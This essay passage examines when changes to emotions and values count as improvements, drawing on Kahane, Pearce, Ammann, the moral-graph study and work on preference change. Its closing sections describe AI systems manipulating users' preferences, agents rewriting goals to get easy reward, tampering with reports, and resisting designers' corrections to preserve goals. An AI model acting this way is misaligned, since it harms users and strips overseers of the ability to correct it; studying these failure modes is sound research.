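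This distinction suggests that fit is at best one of several things that make an emotional change good. A drug that abolished envy might make people happier and kinder. It would also make their emotions fit less well, since their rivals would still have good things that they lacked. Many people would take the drug anyway, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't.

### Drugs that make people feel better

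An emotion can fit its object and still make a person unhappy. *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* (Kahane, 2011) distinguishes hedonic reasons, which are reasons to make people feel as good as possible, from affective reasons, which are reasons to feel a particular way about something. A widow has an affective reason to grieve and a hedonic reason not to. Kahane thinks affective reasons usually take priority. Few people would think it right to take a nice holiday to avoid grieving for someone they loved, even if it worked.

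Someone about to die may have reason to feel regret or satisfaction about her life even if the feeling can't affect anything she does. Kahane uses this example to answer the suggestion that grief matters only because it leads people to behave well.

Kahane then considers a man who has been fired, or is going through a bitter breakup, and is becoming desperate. If the man feels worse than his situation warrants, or for longer, there is a strong case for a pill that lifts his mood. If his unhappiness roughly fits his situation, taking the pill seems wrong to Kahane. On Kahane's view, calling the man depressed is first a judgement about how unhappy he ought to be, and only then a medical one. But Kahane allows that fit may stop taking priority beyond some level of suffering. People sometimes keep very bad news from someone who is already miserable, and few would tell a suicidal man to stay off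 medication because his despair was proportionate.

A pill can raise a problem even when happiness is the right response. Suppose a woman gets wonderful news but is happy only because of her pill. Kahane says that her happiness conforms to her reasons for being happy without responding to them. He compares her to a man whose upbringing stops him from accepting evolution, despite overwhelming evidence, until he takes a pill that makes him believe it. His belief is true, but he doesn't hold it because of the evidence. Kahane thinks this is still better than being wrong, and that feeling the right thing artificially is likewise better than not feeling it. A mood-lifting drug might also make people better at noticing what is good in their lives, and their happiness would then be a response to those good things.

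Kahane adds that natural emotions often fit their objects badly. He cites research suggesting that people differ from birth in how cheerful they are, and that most of them drift back towards their usual level after winning a lottery, losing a spouse or becoming disabled. People don't get used to some things, including constant noise and physical pain. But if the research is right, mood-lifting drugs aren't corrupting emotions that used to track events closely.

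This is a good reply to anyone who thinks natural moods are accurate, but it doesn't show that raising every mood would improve them. Adding five degrees to every reading corrects a thermometer that reads five degrees too low, but it makes an accurate one wrong and doesn't fix one whose needle is nearly stuck. Similarly, a drug that raised every mood equally would help people who are gloomier than they should be, but not people whose moods barely respond to events.

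Kahane thinks most of us may be too gloomy. People usually treat relieving misery as more urgent than adding happiness when they act, but they think it is better to look on the bright side in how they feel, though not to be cheerful while a loved one is dying. From this he tentatively concludes that the good deserves more of our feeling than the bad. His argument rests mostly on intuition, and it will not persuade someone who thinks the world's suffering calls for much more sadness than most people feel.

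If fit matters, it should sometimes make sense to take a drug to feel worse. Kahane points out that people see it as an achievement when someone finally grieves for a childhood loss after years of therapy. *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?* discusses offenders who choose a treatment that helps them feel remorse. Remorse fits what they did, though choosing it would be perverse if only feeling good mattered.

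### Whether a drug-induced emotion is authentic

A common worry about the remorseful offender is that his remorse isn't really his. Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, explains that philosophers disagree about what authenticity is. Essentialists think it means being true to an existing core self, while existentialists think it means choosing who to become, in line with values one would endorse on reflection. An existentialist can say that an offender who chooses remorse is being authentic, but an essentialist may want to know whether the remorse reflects who he already was.

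The philosophers David Wasserman and Matthew Liao avoid this dispute by asking whether a particular emotion is authentic, not whether the person is. Gordon sets out their four conditions:

- Responsiveness. The emotion changes when the facts do, as anger usually fades when you learn that your friend didn't insult you.
- Non-exclusivity. It leaves room for other emotions, so that you can be pleased about a new job and sad about your brother's breakup.
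- Proportionality. Its strength suits its object. Most people grieve less for a stranger than for a parent.
- Lack of alienation. The change doesn't leave you feeling that you are no longer yourself. Wasserman and Liao think this requires you to have sought the change deliberately.

The four conditions don't require the emotion to be spontaneous. After an argument, people sometimes recover their affection for a partner by deliberately thinking about the partner's good qualities, and few people would call that affection fake. A pill that kept someone equally cheerful at weddings and funerals would fail at least the conditions of responsiveness and proportionality. A pill that relieved someone's constant dread but still let her cry at a funeral could meet all four.

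Responsiveness and proportionality are similar to fit, but a fitting emotion can still be objectionable for other reasons. *The Pharmacological Induction of Emotions* (2008), a blog reply to Wasserman and Liao, gives the example of a man who lusts after a woman who won't sleep with him because she can tell he doesn't love her. He takes a pill that makes him love her. She may be lovable, so his love may fit her, but taking the pill still seems like a way of tricking her. The blogger would allow induced emotions that do good, as long as nobody uses them to deceive.

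The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer separates authenticity from fit. She holds that an emotion is authentic if the person feeling it recognises it as their own and identifies with it, however it came about. She draws on the psychiatrist Peter Kramer's accounts of patients who took the antidepressant Prozac. One, Tess, came off the drug and complained that she was no longer herself. Another, Philip, who had had a troubled youth, felt better than well on Prozac but hated it because he felt phony, and he was relieved to get his bitterness back.

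Kraemer's account describes both patients well and explains why a drug can make one person feel authentic and another feel fake. But we can't use it to judge whether either of them changed for the better. Daniel identifies completely with his love of staircases, so it is authentic by this test. Kraemer treats authenticity as only one way to assess an emotion. She also asks whether the emotion is rational, which roughly means whether it fits its object, and whether it coheres with the person's emotional history.

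### Becoming better at feeling

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines emotional capacity as the capacity both to enjoy life and to respond with appropriate feeling to situations and other people. Enhancing it means making someone's emotional character more excellent. He notes that people already attempt this when they try to overcome a phobia they know is irrational or a hatred they recognise as prejudiced. The enhanced person he imagines feels deeper warmth for the people she loves, but still gets angry when anger is justified and constructive.

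Bostrom allows for many kinds of excellent character, but he admits that, apart from clear cases such as suicidal depression, what counts as an enhancement often depends on a person's beliefs about what is valuable. So calling a character excellent doesn't supply a new standard. Fit can define part of what "excellent" means, but people would still disagree about how much joy or calm an excellent character should have.

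### Raising every mood, or attaching joy to other things

More drastically, the philosopher David Pearce proposes in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) using genetic engineering and other technologies to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would always feel wonderful, but more so about some things than others. BLTC's *Superhappiness*, a later text from Pearce's organisation, says that people could keep most of their existing preferences; for example, someone who preferred Beethoven to Brahms would still do so.

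Here is how this differs from shuffling a person's moods. The numbers are invented, and moods below zero are unpleasant.

| What happens | Mood now | Raised | Shuffled | Constant bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend dies | −5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| An ordinary Tuesday | 0 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| A sister gets married | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The raised moods keep their order, so the friend's death still feels the worst of the three events, even though it now feels as good as the wedding used to. In the shuffled column, the death feels the best. Three moods can be assigned to three events in six ways, and only one keeps the order, so a random shuffle has a five in six chance of losing it.

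The raised moods also keep their relative spacing, because each new mood is 7 plus 0.4 times the old one. A change of this form would never alter the choices, even risky ones, of a person who maximized expected utility and used these moods as the scores. For example, an even chance of the best or the worst event used to score 0, the same as an ordinary Tuesday, and now both score 7. If the moods had become 5, 8.9 and 9 instead, their order would be the same, but Tuesday would score 8.9 against 7 for the gamble, and the person would become much more cautious.

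Constant bliss removes the differences altogether. Pearce mentions it as a possible lifestyle but doesn't recommend it, and he compares it to rats that press a lever for days to stimulate their own brains. The Scottish woman who smelled her burning flesh before she noticed the burn shows why differences matter. A drop from 9 to 5 might have warned her if it was sharp enough to get her attention. Whether human brains could work like this is unknown. Bostrom suspects that people as they are now would become manic beyond some level of happiness, though differently built minds might not.

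In *Emotional Involvement* (2009), the essay that followed *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky warns about changing which things make people happy. Someone who wanted more happiness could find out what happens often, or what is easy, and attach happy feelings to that. His example is making isolated video games artificially more involving. People who do this, he writes, have "pretty much given up on eudaimonia and moved to maximizing happiness". Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek idea of living well, rather than just feeling good.

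Suppose a man passes 20 bus stops a day and sees his grown-up daughter once a month. If his greatest joy were attached to bus stops, he would feel it far more often. But he would also have a reason to cancel on his daughter and ride the bus. Raising all his moods in the way Pearce describes wouldn't give him that reason, since he would still enjoy her visits more than bus stops.

One reader asked why changing the world should be more worthwhile than changing the feeling. We can't treat the emotions evolution gave us as sacred, the reader argued, or we would have to keep racial prejudice. That is true, but judging emotions by fit doesn't require treating them as sacred. It lets us reject racial contempt, which doesn't fit its object, and keep a father's joy at seeing his daughter, which does. Taking more pleasure in common or easy things isn't always a mistake, either. A person who learns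 to enjoy birdsong on the way to work may be noticing something that was good all along. Yudkowsky criticizes choosing what to enjoy because it is frequent or easy, without asking whether it merits the joy.

### Whether grief has to hurt

If only order and spacing mattered, Pearce's raised moods would fit the world as well as ours do. The friend's death is the difficult case. Pearce says in *Superhappiness* that if he fell under a bus, he would want his friends' well-being to drop, because otherwise he could hardly think of them as friends. But he thinks people who value their friends shouldn't want them to suffer, so he can ask for no more than a drop. Kahane, by contrast, holds that we should feel bad about bad things, and a mood of 5 doesn't feel bad.

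Zero on a mood scale separates feelings that a person would be glad to have continue from those they want to stop, other things being equal, because they dislike how they feel. Pearce's supporters could compare moods to temperatures, which can be measured just as accurately on the Kelvin scale, where there are no negative numbers and minus 5 degrees Celsius becomes about 268. The comparison is weak because the zero on a mood scale, unlike zero Celsius, isn't arbitrary.

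A widower at his wife's funeral might feel as good as people now feel at weddings, though much less good than he did last week. He misses her and would give up almost anything to have her back. As with Alea's disgust, whether he is grieving depends on whether the emotion is the feeling or the urge to act. Most people would probably say grief is the feeling, and he feels her death as a smaller pleasure instead of a loss.

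But this doesn't mean grief has to hurt as much as it does now. Kahane notes that we comfort people in deep grief partly because they are in pain. If every mood in the table rose by 4, the three would be −1, 4 and 9. Their order and spacing would stay the same, and the death would still hurt. Under the reversal test, anyone who objects to this milder change, and wouldn't want grief to hurt more either, has to explain why the current amount of pain is better than both.

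### Where fit gives no clear answer

Fear is the easiest emotion to check, because people can find out whether a thing is likely to injure them. Amusement and disgust are harder. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, D'Arms and Jacobson hold that a thing is funny if amusement is the correct response to it, not merely because people laugh. But they also call the reasons involved "anthropocentric". Rotting meat merits disgust from humans, yet it would be odd to say that vultures are mistaken about it. If engineers gave people the tastes of vultures, it is unclear whether those people would be failing to notice that rotting meat is disgusting or whether it would no longer be disgusting for them.

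Pearce makes a similar point about sexual attraction. He argues that if people's brains were altered so that they found 80-year-olds sexier than 20-year-olds, their perception would be no more or less authentic than our present one, which evolution shaped to spread genes. We have no obvious way to show he is wrong by asking whether the attraction fits its object.

Even fear depends partly on what a person values. If Daniel's son runs into the road, Daniel can correctly see that a car might hit the boy and still feel no fear, because he no longer cares what happens to him. We can say that Daniel's calm doesn't fit only if we say that his son matters whether or not Daniel cares, which returns us to the dispute between realists and constructivists.

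There are also more things that warrant emotion than anyone could respond to. Every death reported in a newspaper is a loss, and a reader who grieved properly for each would have time for nothing else. Kahane admits that we know much less about what to feel overall than about what to feel towards one thing. For example, nobody has settled whether it is better to feel intensely or moderately, or whether joy and sadness should mix or take turns. Two people's emotions could fit their objects equally well, and the two could still lead very different emotional lives.

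The standard is weakest for emotions that nobody has had before. Bostrom thinks there may be valuable ones that human brains can't produce. A child who can't see the point of romantic love can ask adults what it is a response to, but nobody could answer that question about a new emotion. Some new emotions would come with an object, such as the reverse of pain in Bear's novel, which is supposed to signal healing. Doctors could check whether it occurred when a wound was closing. But if a drug caused an unfamiliar feeling with no indication of what it was about, there would be nothing to check it against. At first, the people who took it could report only whether they liked the feeling, though they might eventually agree on what it suited, as wine tasters agree on words for flavours.

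## Judging a change by how it comes about

We may not know what a feeling that nobody has had before is a fitting response to, but we can still ask how people came to have it. Suppose two people have the same unfamiliar feeling. One knowingly took a new drug in small doses and could have stopped at any time. A stranger slipped the same drug into the other person's drink. Most people would object to what the stranger did even before knowing whether the feeling was good.

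A change of values is legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whatever the resulting values are. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, defended this standard in 2023 with the example of two people who come to love jazz. David nods off at a concert but suspects that his friend, who adores the music, hears something he doesn't. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it, and she comes to love it as well. Since both end up loving the same music, that love can't be what makes Elsa's change illegitimate.

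Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns a government's procedures. A fairly elected government can be legitimate and still pass foolish laws. She judges a change by its process because a change of values also changes the standard for judging the result. This is why Daniel and his wife couldn't agree.

Ammann judges a change by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. David could have given up on jazz after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to choose. Ammann adds a harder case, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a few weeks of watching videos that a website kept recommending. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the recommendations served the website owner's commercial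 interests, and such feeds can become compulsive. She considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Daniel slept through his change and had no say in it, so it fails the test. It would have failed even if the dice had made him a kinder father. If he had volunteered, he would have chosen to start the change but still couldn't have guided it. Random replacement therefore fails the test, but that doesn't show that it makes people's values worse on average, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

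### What readers objected to

One reader thought the cult was a poor example, because cults lose nearly everyone they recruit, while ordinary social groups change people's values all the time. The reader said that people who join a new group at first only pretend to share its values, but pretending is hard to keep up, so they gradually come to hold those values. Hardly anyone decides to let this happen, and the reader thought it was usually fine.

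This is a serious problem for a test of self-determination. Children don't direct their upbringing, and nobody can halt adolescence if they dislike where it is going. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to try it on parenting and education. Until somebody does, the account works best for adults who already have values of their own.

The same reader considered two other rules, but both face counterexamples. The first calls a change illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain, as when an iron rod goes through someone's skull or heroin floods their reward system. But antidepressants also act directly on the brain, and few people would call recovery from depression illegitimate. The second rule accepts a change caused by a drug if the patient took the drug voluntarily. But a patient could willingly take a pill that usually cures depression and, through rare bad luck,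 develop schizophrenia, which they hadn't agreed to.

Ammann's test works fairly well for these cases, because a patient who dislikes an antidepressant can usually stop taking it with a doctor's help, while psychosis can take away the judgement needed to change course. The test works less well for the Parkinson's patients whose drugs made them gamble. They were able to stop taking the pills, but that ability does little to protect a patient if the drug has removed the wish to stop.

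A year before Ammann's related proposal, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argued that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that these matter too. The paper cites the philosopher Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because its victims can't correctly understand why they want what they want. His objection doesn't apply to a patient who knows that a drug lifted her mood. The paper also cites Sunstein, who calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The drug acts on her mood without engaging that capacity, so Sunstein's test would need an exception for treatment she chose. Preferences about method may not settle the matter either, because Elsa may by now approve of the cult's methods.

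Another reader argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping would be dangerous. This reader's test was whether the person would endorse the change both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann found this appealing but, like Carlsmith, doubted that each person has a single ideal self. She also admitted that her own standard would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, unless the button somehow gave each of them a proper say. She would accept that loss because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse.

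### Working towards a value

Requiring prior approval works poorly in David's case, because he had little reason to want to love jazz before he did. The philosopher Agnes Callard explains such cases as aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they don't yet fully grasp. Aspirants act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect sense that something is good. At first David can say only that his friend seems to hear something in the music. Later he can say what it is and see that his first reason was a rough version of the one he has now.

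Callard's aspirant is better placed than Paul's future vampire, who has to choose once, without knowing what being a vampire is like. David learns a little more at each concert and can use what he learns to decide whether to go to the next. Callard therefore regards aspiration as a rational way to acquire a value.

A sceptic could reply that David's values never changed. Maybe he always valued pleasure for its own sake, and jazz is just a new means to it. Ammann answers that we can always imagine some deeper value that stayed the same, so this explanation would fit any change. Kubala's test for trashy television also counts against this reply, because David would probably miss jazz even if he found an equally pleasant hobby.

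Aspiration is a good way of learning to value something, but it doesn't guarantee that the thing is worth valuing. Elsa might have joined the cult because she sensed something profound in it. A timid man could admire ruthless people for reasons he can't quite explain, aspire to be like them, and become ruthless through patient practice. Aspiration also requires a first glimpse of what is to be valued, so no one can aspire to an emotion unlike any that people have had.

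### Changes that correct a mistake

The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed a way to show that a change is an improvement without appealing to an ultimate moral rule. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) explains that, on his account, moving from one outlook to another is a gain if the new outlook corrects an error or omission in the old one, so only that particular step needs defending.

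Ammann's example of a woman called Clara fits this well, although Ammann uses it for another purpose. Clara thinks honesty means never knowingly saying anything false. Then she notices that people can deceive each other with true statements, and widens her idea of honesty to rule that out. The new idea keeps what she cared about in the old one and adds something she had missed, which she would overlook again if she went back.

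Daniel might say that he has corrected an omission too, because he used to overlook staircases. But he could have corrected it by climbing staircases with his children, so it doesn't explain why he should stop loving them.

Klingefjord and colleagues built a procedure on this idea, to decide which values a chatbot should follow. They tried it on 500 Americans who represented the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It works like this:

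1. Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, or how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. A chatbot running on GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. It then writes a "values card" listing what matters to them for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and intimate, but only intimacy would go on the card.
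2. GPT-4 writes stories about imaginary people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser. A value counts as wiser in some situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because it makes clear what mattered in the old value or balances it with other concerns.
3. The researchers draw an arrow from one value to another wherever most participants agree that the second is wiser. They call the result a moral graph. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links leading to them, then picks out the values that the arrows favour.

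The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop where following the arrows toward wiser values led back to the start. Participants agreed that a parent trying to motivate a child becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since moving between those shifts the parent's focus without correcting anything.

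About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the second figure as the share of people with a less wise value who put the winning one ahead of their own, which would be a stronger result.

The interviews revealed what lay behind participants' slogans, though not always completely. One participant began by saying that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot questioned her, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. According to her card, the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this only for Christians, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion.

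The graph is weaker evidence that these moves correct errors. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A better test would give other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite move. Participants also judged changes in imaginary people, and the median participant spent only 15 minutes on the whole process.

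One result suggests that the graph did more than count popular opinions. The researchers found 60 interviews in which a woman said she had had or considered an abortion. These women most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

A follow-up paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to markets and governments. It criticises describing people only by their preferences, because a list of preferences doesn't record the reasons for them. Someone who puts career before family because of ambition looks the same as someone who does so under social pressure. When a society stops accepting slavery, the list shows only that its preferences have changed. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which also record why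 people hold a value and how it relates to other values. For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value such as respect for the other person might explain which should come first.

They describe this work as still mostly theoretical, and they leave open how to tell whether an AI system that helps someone think about their values is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating them. A standard based on process has to distinguish the two.

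### Telling a change of mind from noise

Before asking whether a change was legitimate, we need to know that the person's values changed at all. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and years of life the patient would gain.

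The study had five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

When participants saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Someone tossing a coin would have departed from it about 34–38% of the time, so most people were far from answering at random. They were steadier when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other than when the facts were more evenly balanced.

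The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. A person's models tended to be less alike when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The averages hid large differences between people. About 150 participants were relatively steady in their answers and their models, and they came to rely more on whatever they considered most important. About 150 others were unsteady in both and kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

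Even the steady group is hard to interpret. People who rely on fewer facts in the fifth session may have worked out what they really care about, or they may be tired and taking a shortcut. An AI system that allocates kidneys on their behalf should follow their latest answers only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it is from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons. Those reasons are imperfect evidence too, since the factors people said they used didn't always match the ones their choices suggested.

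The study covered only days, and most participants were presumably not facing anything that would transform their lives, so we can learn little from it about how far moral views move over decades. But it does give us reason to be cautious when people, including ourselves, claim to have had a change of heart, if the evidence is that they answered a hard question differently on a different day.

### Systems that change the people they serve

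So far, the person who changes has mostly been the one who judged the change. An AI assistant that learns what someone wants and then acts on it can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen without anyone intending it.

In one example, a system decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. The total is positive by the third showing, so a system designed to maximise Bob's satisfaction over three or more steps will convert him, although he would have refused at the start.

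Going by Bob's original values instead can also fail. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and try to win him back if he changes his mind. Acting on original values can even cause a person to lose them. Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant could encourage him to become one, but he will hate the life once he lives it. If the assistant kept following his original ambition, he would stay miserable.

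Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for such a system and find a flaw in each:

| What the system goes by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | It makes people easier to satisfy |
| Their values at the end | Any influence is fine if they end up pleased |
| Their values at the start | It locks those values in, or causes later misery |
| The values they would have had without it | It can't help them become better than that |
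| Their values at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their values right now, ignoring the future | It misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of values they could come to have, all of which must approve | Often only doing nothing passes |

We can't tell from Bob's scores what is wrong with the system's influence on him. Suppose the system had instead coaxed him into exercise, which he hated at first and then loved. The scores could be identical, yet many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right rule sometimes can't be derived from the mathematics. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory.

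Perhaps an assistant could instead go by what a person would want if they were better informed. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution that works when people's preferences change only because they learn something. But they argue that it doesn't settle cases in which values themselves change through drift, choice or a transformative experience. A woman who enters a convent may know no more or less about the world than she did before. Neither her old values nor her new ones are then better informed, so this approach doesn't tell the assistant which to serve.

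Tan and colleagues suggest modelling the system on a good human assistant, who lets people develop their values through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them. That seems a sensible aim, but it still relies on a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence, which they think society will have to draw.

### Whether a sound process can lead to terrible values

The timid man who practised being ruthless chose his goal, understood what he was doing and could have stopped at any point. His change passes Ammann's test, even though his employees will suffer for it. A reader of the novel that turns altruists into egoists could also have put it down after any chapter. Ammann can accept both results, because she distinguishes how a change came about from whether it is morally good. But this means her test alone can't separate good emotional changes from bad ones.

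An unacceptable process can also have a welcome result. If a blow to the head cured the contented bigot of his contempt, he would have had no more say in the change than Daniel had in his. The people he used to despise would still be better off, and wanting the contempt back would be strange.

Taylor's idea of checking whether the new outlook corrects an error does not close the gap, because people use the values they already have to decide what counts as an error. Huckleberry Finn thought his sympathy for a runaway slave was wicked. Most of his neighbours might well have said that a boy who learned to put the law before his feelings had become wiser. To explain why they would have been wrong, we have to make a judgement of fit about the man who was running away, such as that he deserved the sympathy.

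The process standard is more useful for deciding what people may do to each other. Daniel's wife may be right that his old emotions were better, and his new ones certainly came about in an unacceptable way. But if she put a drug in his coffee to reverse the change, the Daniel who exists now would experience a second change that he had no say in, so her position differs from that of someone taking back a stolen bicycle. She can instead follow the example of David's friend and keep inviting Daniel to the playground. He can leave whenever he likes, and he may never feel anything there.

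## Why a self-modifying agent's values may drift

The timid man who practised being ruthless made each choice with the values his earlier practice had left him. A self-modifying agent, one that can alter its own goals, reasoning or physical make-up, would likewise make each revision with the values left by earlier ones. People can so far alter themselves only crudely, but a computer program with access to its own code could do it directly. The danger is value drift, in which the agent's values gradually move away from where they began without the agent ever deciding where they should end up.

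*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes a well-known argument that almost any advanced AI system would protect its goals from change, which suggests that its values shouldn't drift. Such a system picks actions by how well they serve its goals. Changing those goals is one possible action, and it affects everything the system does afterwards. A successor with different goals would usually serve the original ones less well, so the system has a reason not to create one. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave about the paper, includes the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them.

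*Preference stability*, an article on the website LessWrong, gives a version of the usual illustration, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone murdered. He only has to care about the victims to reason like this, and needn't be attached to his own personality. It makes no difference to him that he would be happy with the pill after taking it.

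An agent that cared only about paperclips would reason in the same way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of one that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal, and decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips.

Agents sometimes have a reason to change their goals. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system that had become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and one that had lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Omohundro's talk mentions an agent that makes itself value revenge, and lets its enemies know, so that they will leave it alone. These agents change their goals because they expect this to serve their existing goals. Gandhi might similarly take the pill if somebody would otherwise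 kill a million people.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that it wouldn't be irrational for an agent to drop a goal. This kind of rationality requires an agent to pursue the goals it has, and once it has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal. This may be right, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on goal-dropping being irrational. An agent that does whatever it expects to serve its present goals will usually keep them. The argument fails for an agent that cares only about the present moment, because such an agent doesn't mind what its successors do.

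### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. In their main example, a program plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace this goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1, however badly the game is going.

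Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how its altered self would choose.

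Suppose that careful play earns an average of 0.5 per move by the original goal, and that careless play earns 0.1. These figures are invented. The agent also cares less about later moves, and multiplies the value of each by a discount factor, γ, for every move it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a steady score of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Here is how each agent scores the moves after its decision:

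| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to the easy goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent judges the change by how much it will approve afterwards, so it takes the easiest way to get that approval. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, switching to a goal that everything satisfies is always an optimal choice. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent might accidentally ruin its own play because it doesn't realise that the command would affect its moves. The realistic agent refuses to switch because it judges the change by its current values, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill.

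The main theorem is that a realistic agent never makes a harmful change to itself. More exactly, at every later step, the version in charge makes a choice worth as much, by the original goal, as the one the first version would have made. The proof starts from the fact that choosing a successor is one of the first version's actions. If a successor would choose badly in some situation that might arise, picking it has a lower expected score than staying the same, so a perfect chooser won't pick it. The successor it does pick must therefore also choose perfectly by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

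The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as it loses nothing. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent would change itself only if it gained something. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and let the agent choose freely between equally good options.

But the theorem also assumes that the agent's first version chooses perfectly and foresees what each change to itself would do. Its goal can't reward or punish self-modification as such, and its beliefs about how the world will respond can't depend on which changes it has made. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. On the other hand, the model lets the agent make any change at any time, while real agents have fewer opportunities to damage themselves.

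Even if the assumptions hold, the agent can behave badly. If its designers made a mistake in the original goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It could also tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, which would earn more reward without changing the goal.

### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly, so we need to know whether an almost perfect one would be almost as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it might not be. They consider an agent whose choices cost it at most a small amount, ε, compared with the best it could do. If it can modify itself, then the value it can expect to lose from step t onwards, measured from that step, is at most

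min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is simply everything there is to lose. The first comes from discounting. A loss of a given size at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much at the start, so an agent that overlooks losses of ε today can overlook a much larger loss that is far away. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the limit grows like this:

| Step | Most the agent can expect to lose from then on, out of 10 |
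|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 51 | 1.9 |
| 67 | 10 |

At the start, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts as a loss of less than 0.01. An agent that discounts less stays safe for longer. With γ = 0.99 and ε again a thousandth of the total, the limit doesn't reach the total until step 689.

In this model, mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its goal misjudges the value of each moment by up to 0.01. With γ at 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, and this limit never grows. The agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong goal, so its successors act on that goal too. Tětek and colleagues find that slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or slightly too much impatience, don't get worse over time either.

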